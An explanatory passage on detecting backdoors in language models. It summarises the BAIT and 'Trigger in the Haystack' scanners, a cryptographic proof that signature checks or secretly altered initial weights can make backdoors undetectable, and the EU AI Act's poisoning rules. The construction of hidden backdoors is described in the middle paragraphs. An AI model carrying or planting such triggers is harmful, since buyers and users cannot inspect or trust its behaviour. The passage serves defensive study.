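
Someone who downloads a model usually can't filter its training data, trace a bad output back to that data, or change how the developer trained the model. They can still use the defences Li and colleagues describe, which are to look for signs of poisoning in the model, screen its inputs, or train it further towards normal behaviour.

For an image classifier, a scanner can take each class in turn and search for a small pattern that makes the model assign every image to it. A language model has far too many possible outputs to try each one, so *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to write a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned that each word of the sentence follows the one before. For each token in the vocabulary, BAIT starts the answers to many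 harmless prompts with that token and checks whether the model continues all of them with the same text at unusually high probability. On 153 models, it outperformed five earlier methods without knowing either the trigger or the output. But it relies on the output being fixed, so it is less suited to a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code in many different ways.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a scanner that uses memorisation to find backdoor triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and suitable prompts can make them reproduce fragments that contain the trigger. The scanner tests which fragments produce the attention and output patterns typical of a trigger. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of backdoored models without prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

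These results are encouraging for defending against backdoors planted in fine-tuning, where a model may be trained on each poison several times. A model trained only once on each of 250 poisons, among billions of documents, may not reproduce them as readily. The method also has less evidence to use when the trigger is a broad topic, or when a trait spread through subliminal learning and no training text states it.

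In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no scanner can find every backdoor. In one construction, a malicious trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature to a classifier. With the secret key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the classifier then gives the trainer's chosen answer. Anyone who lacks the key and can only submit inputs has no practical way to find an input that activates the backdoor, or to tell the classifier from one without a backdoor.

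A second construction remains undetectable even when every parameter can be inspected, though only for certain simple kinds of network. The trainer uses clean data and the normal training algorithm, but draws the random starting values from a secretly altered distribution. No efficient test can distinguish these values from values drawn from the unaltered distribution without the key.

This result concerns model poisoning, not data poisoning. The backdoor leaves no poison in the data, and an attacker who only supplies training examples can't add a signature check to the victim's code or choose the victim's random numbers. The proof shows that a buyer can't rely on inspection to ensure that an untrusted supplier's model is safe, but it doesn't show that poisoned data can create an equally well-hidden backdoor in a model that an honest developer trains.

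### What EU law requires

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or as safety components of products, to include measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. It also lists model poisoning and adversarial examples. It doesn't prescribe a method or set the number of poisoned examples a system must withstand.

The duty was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.
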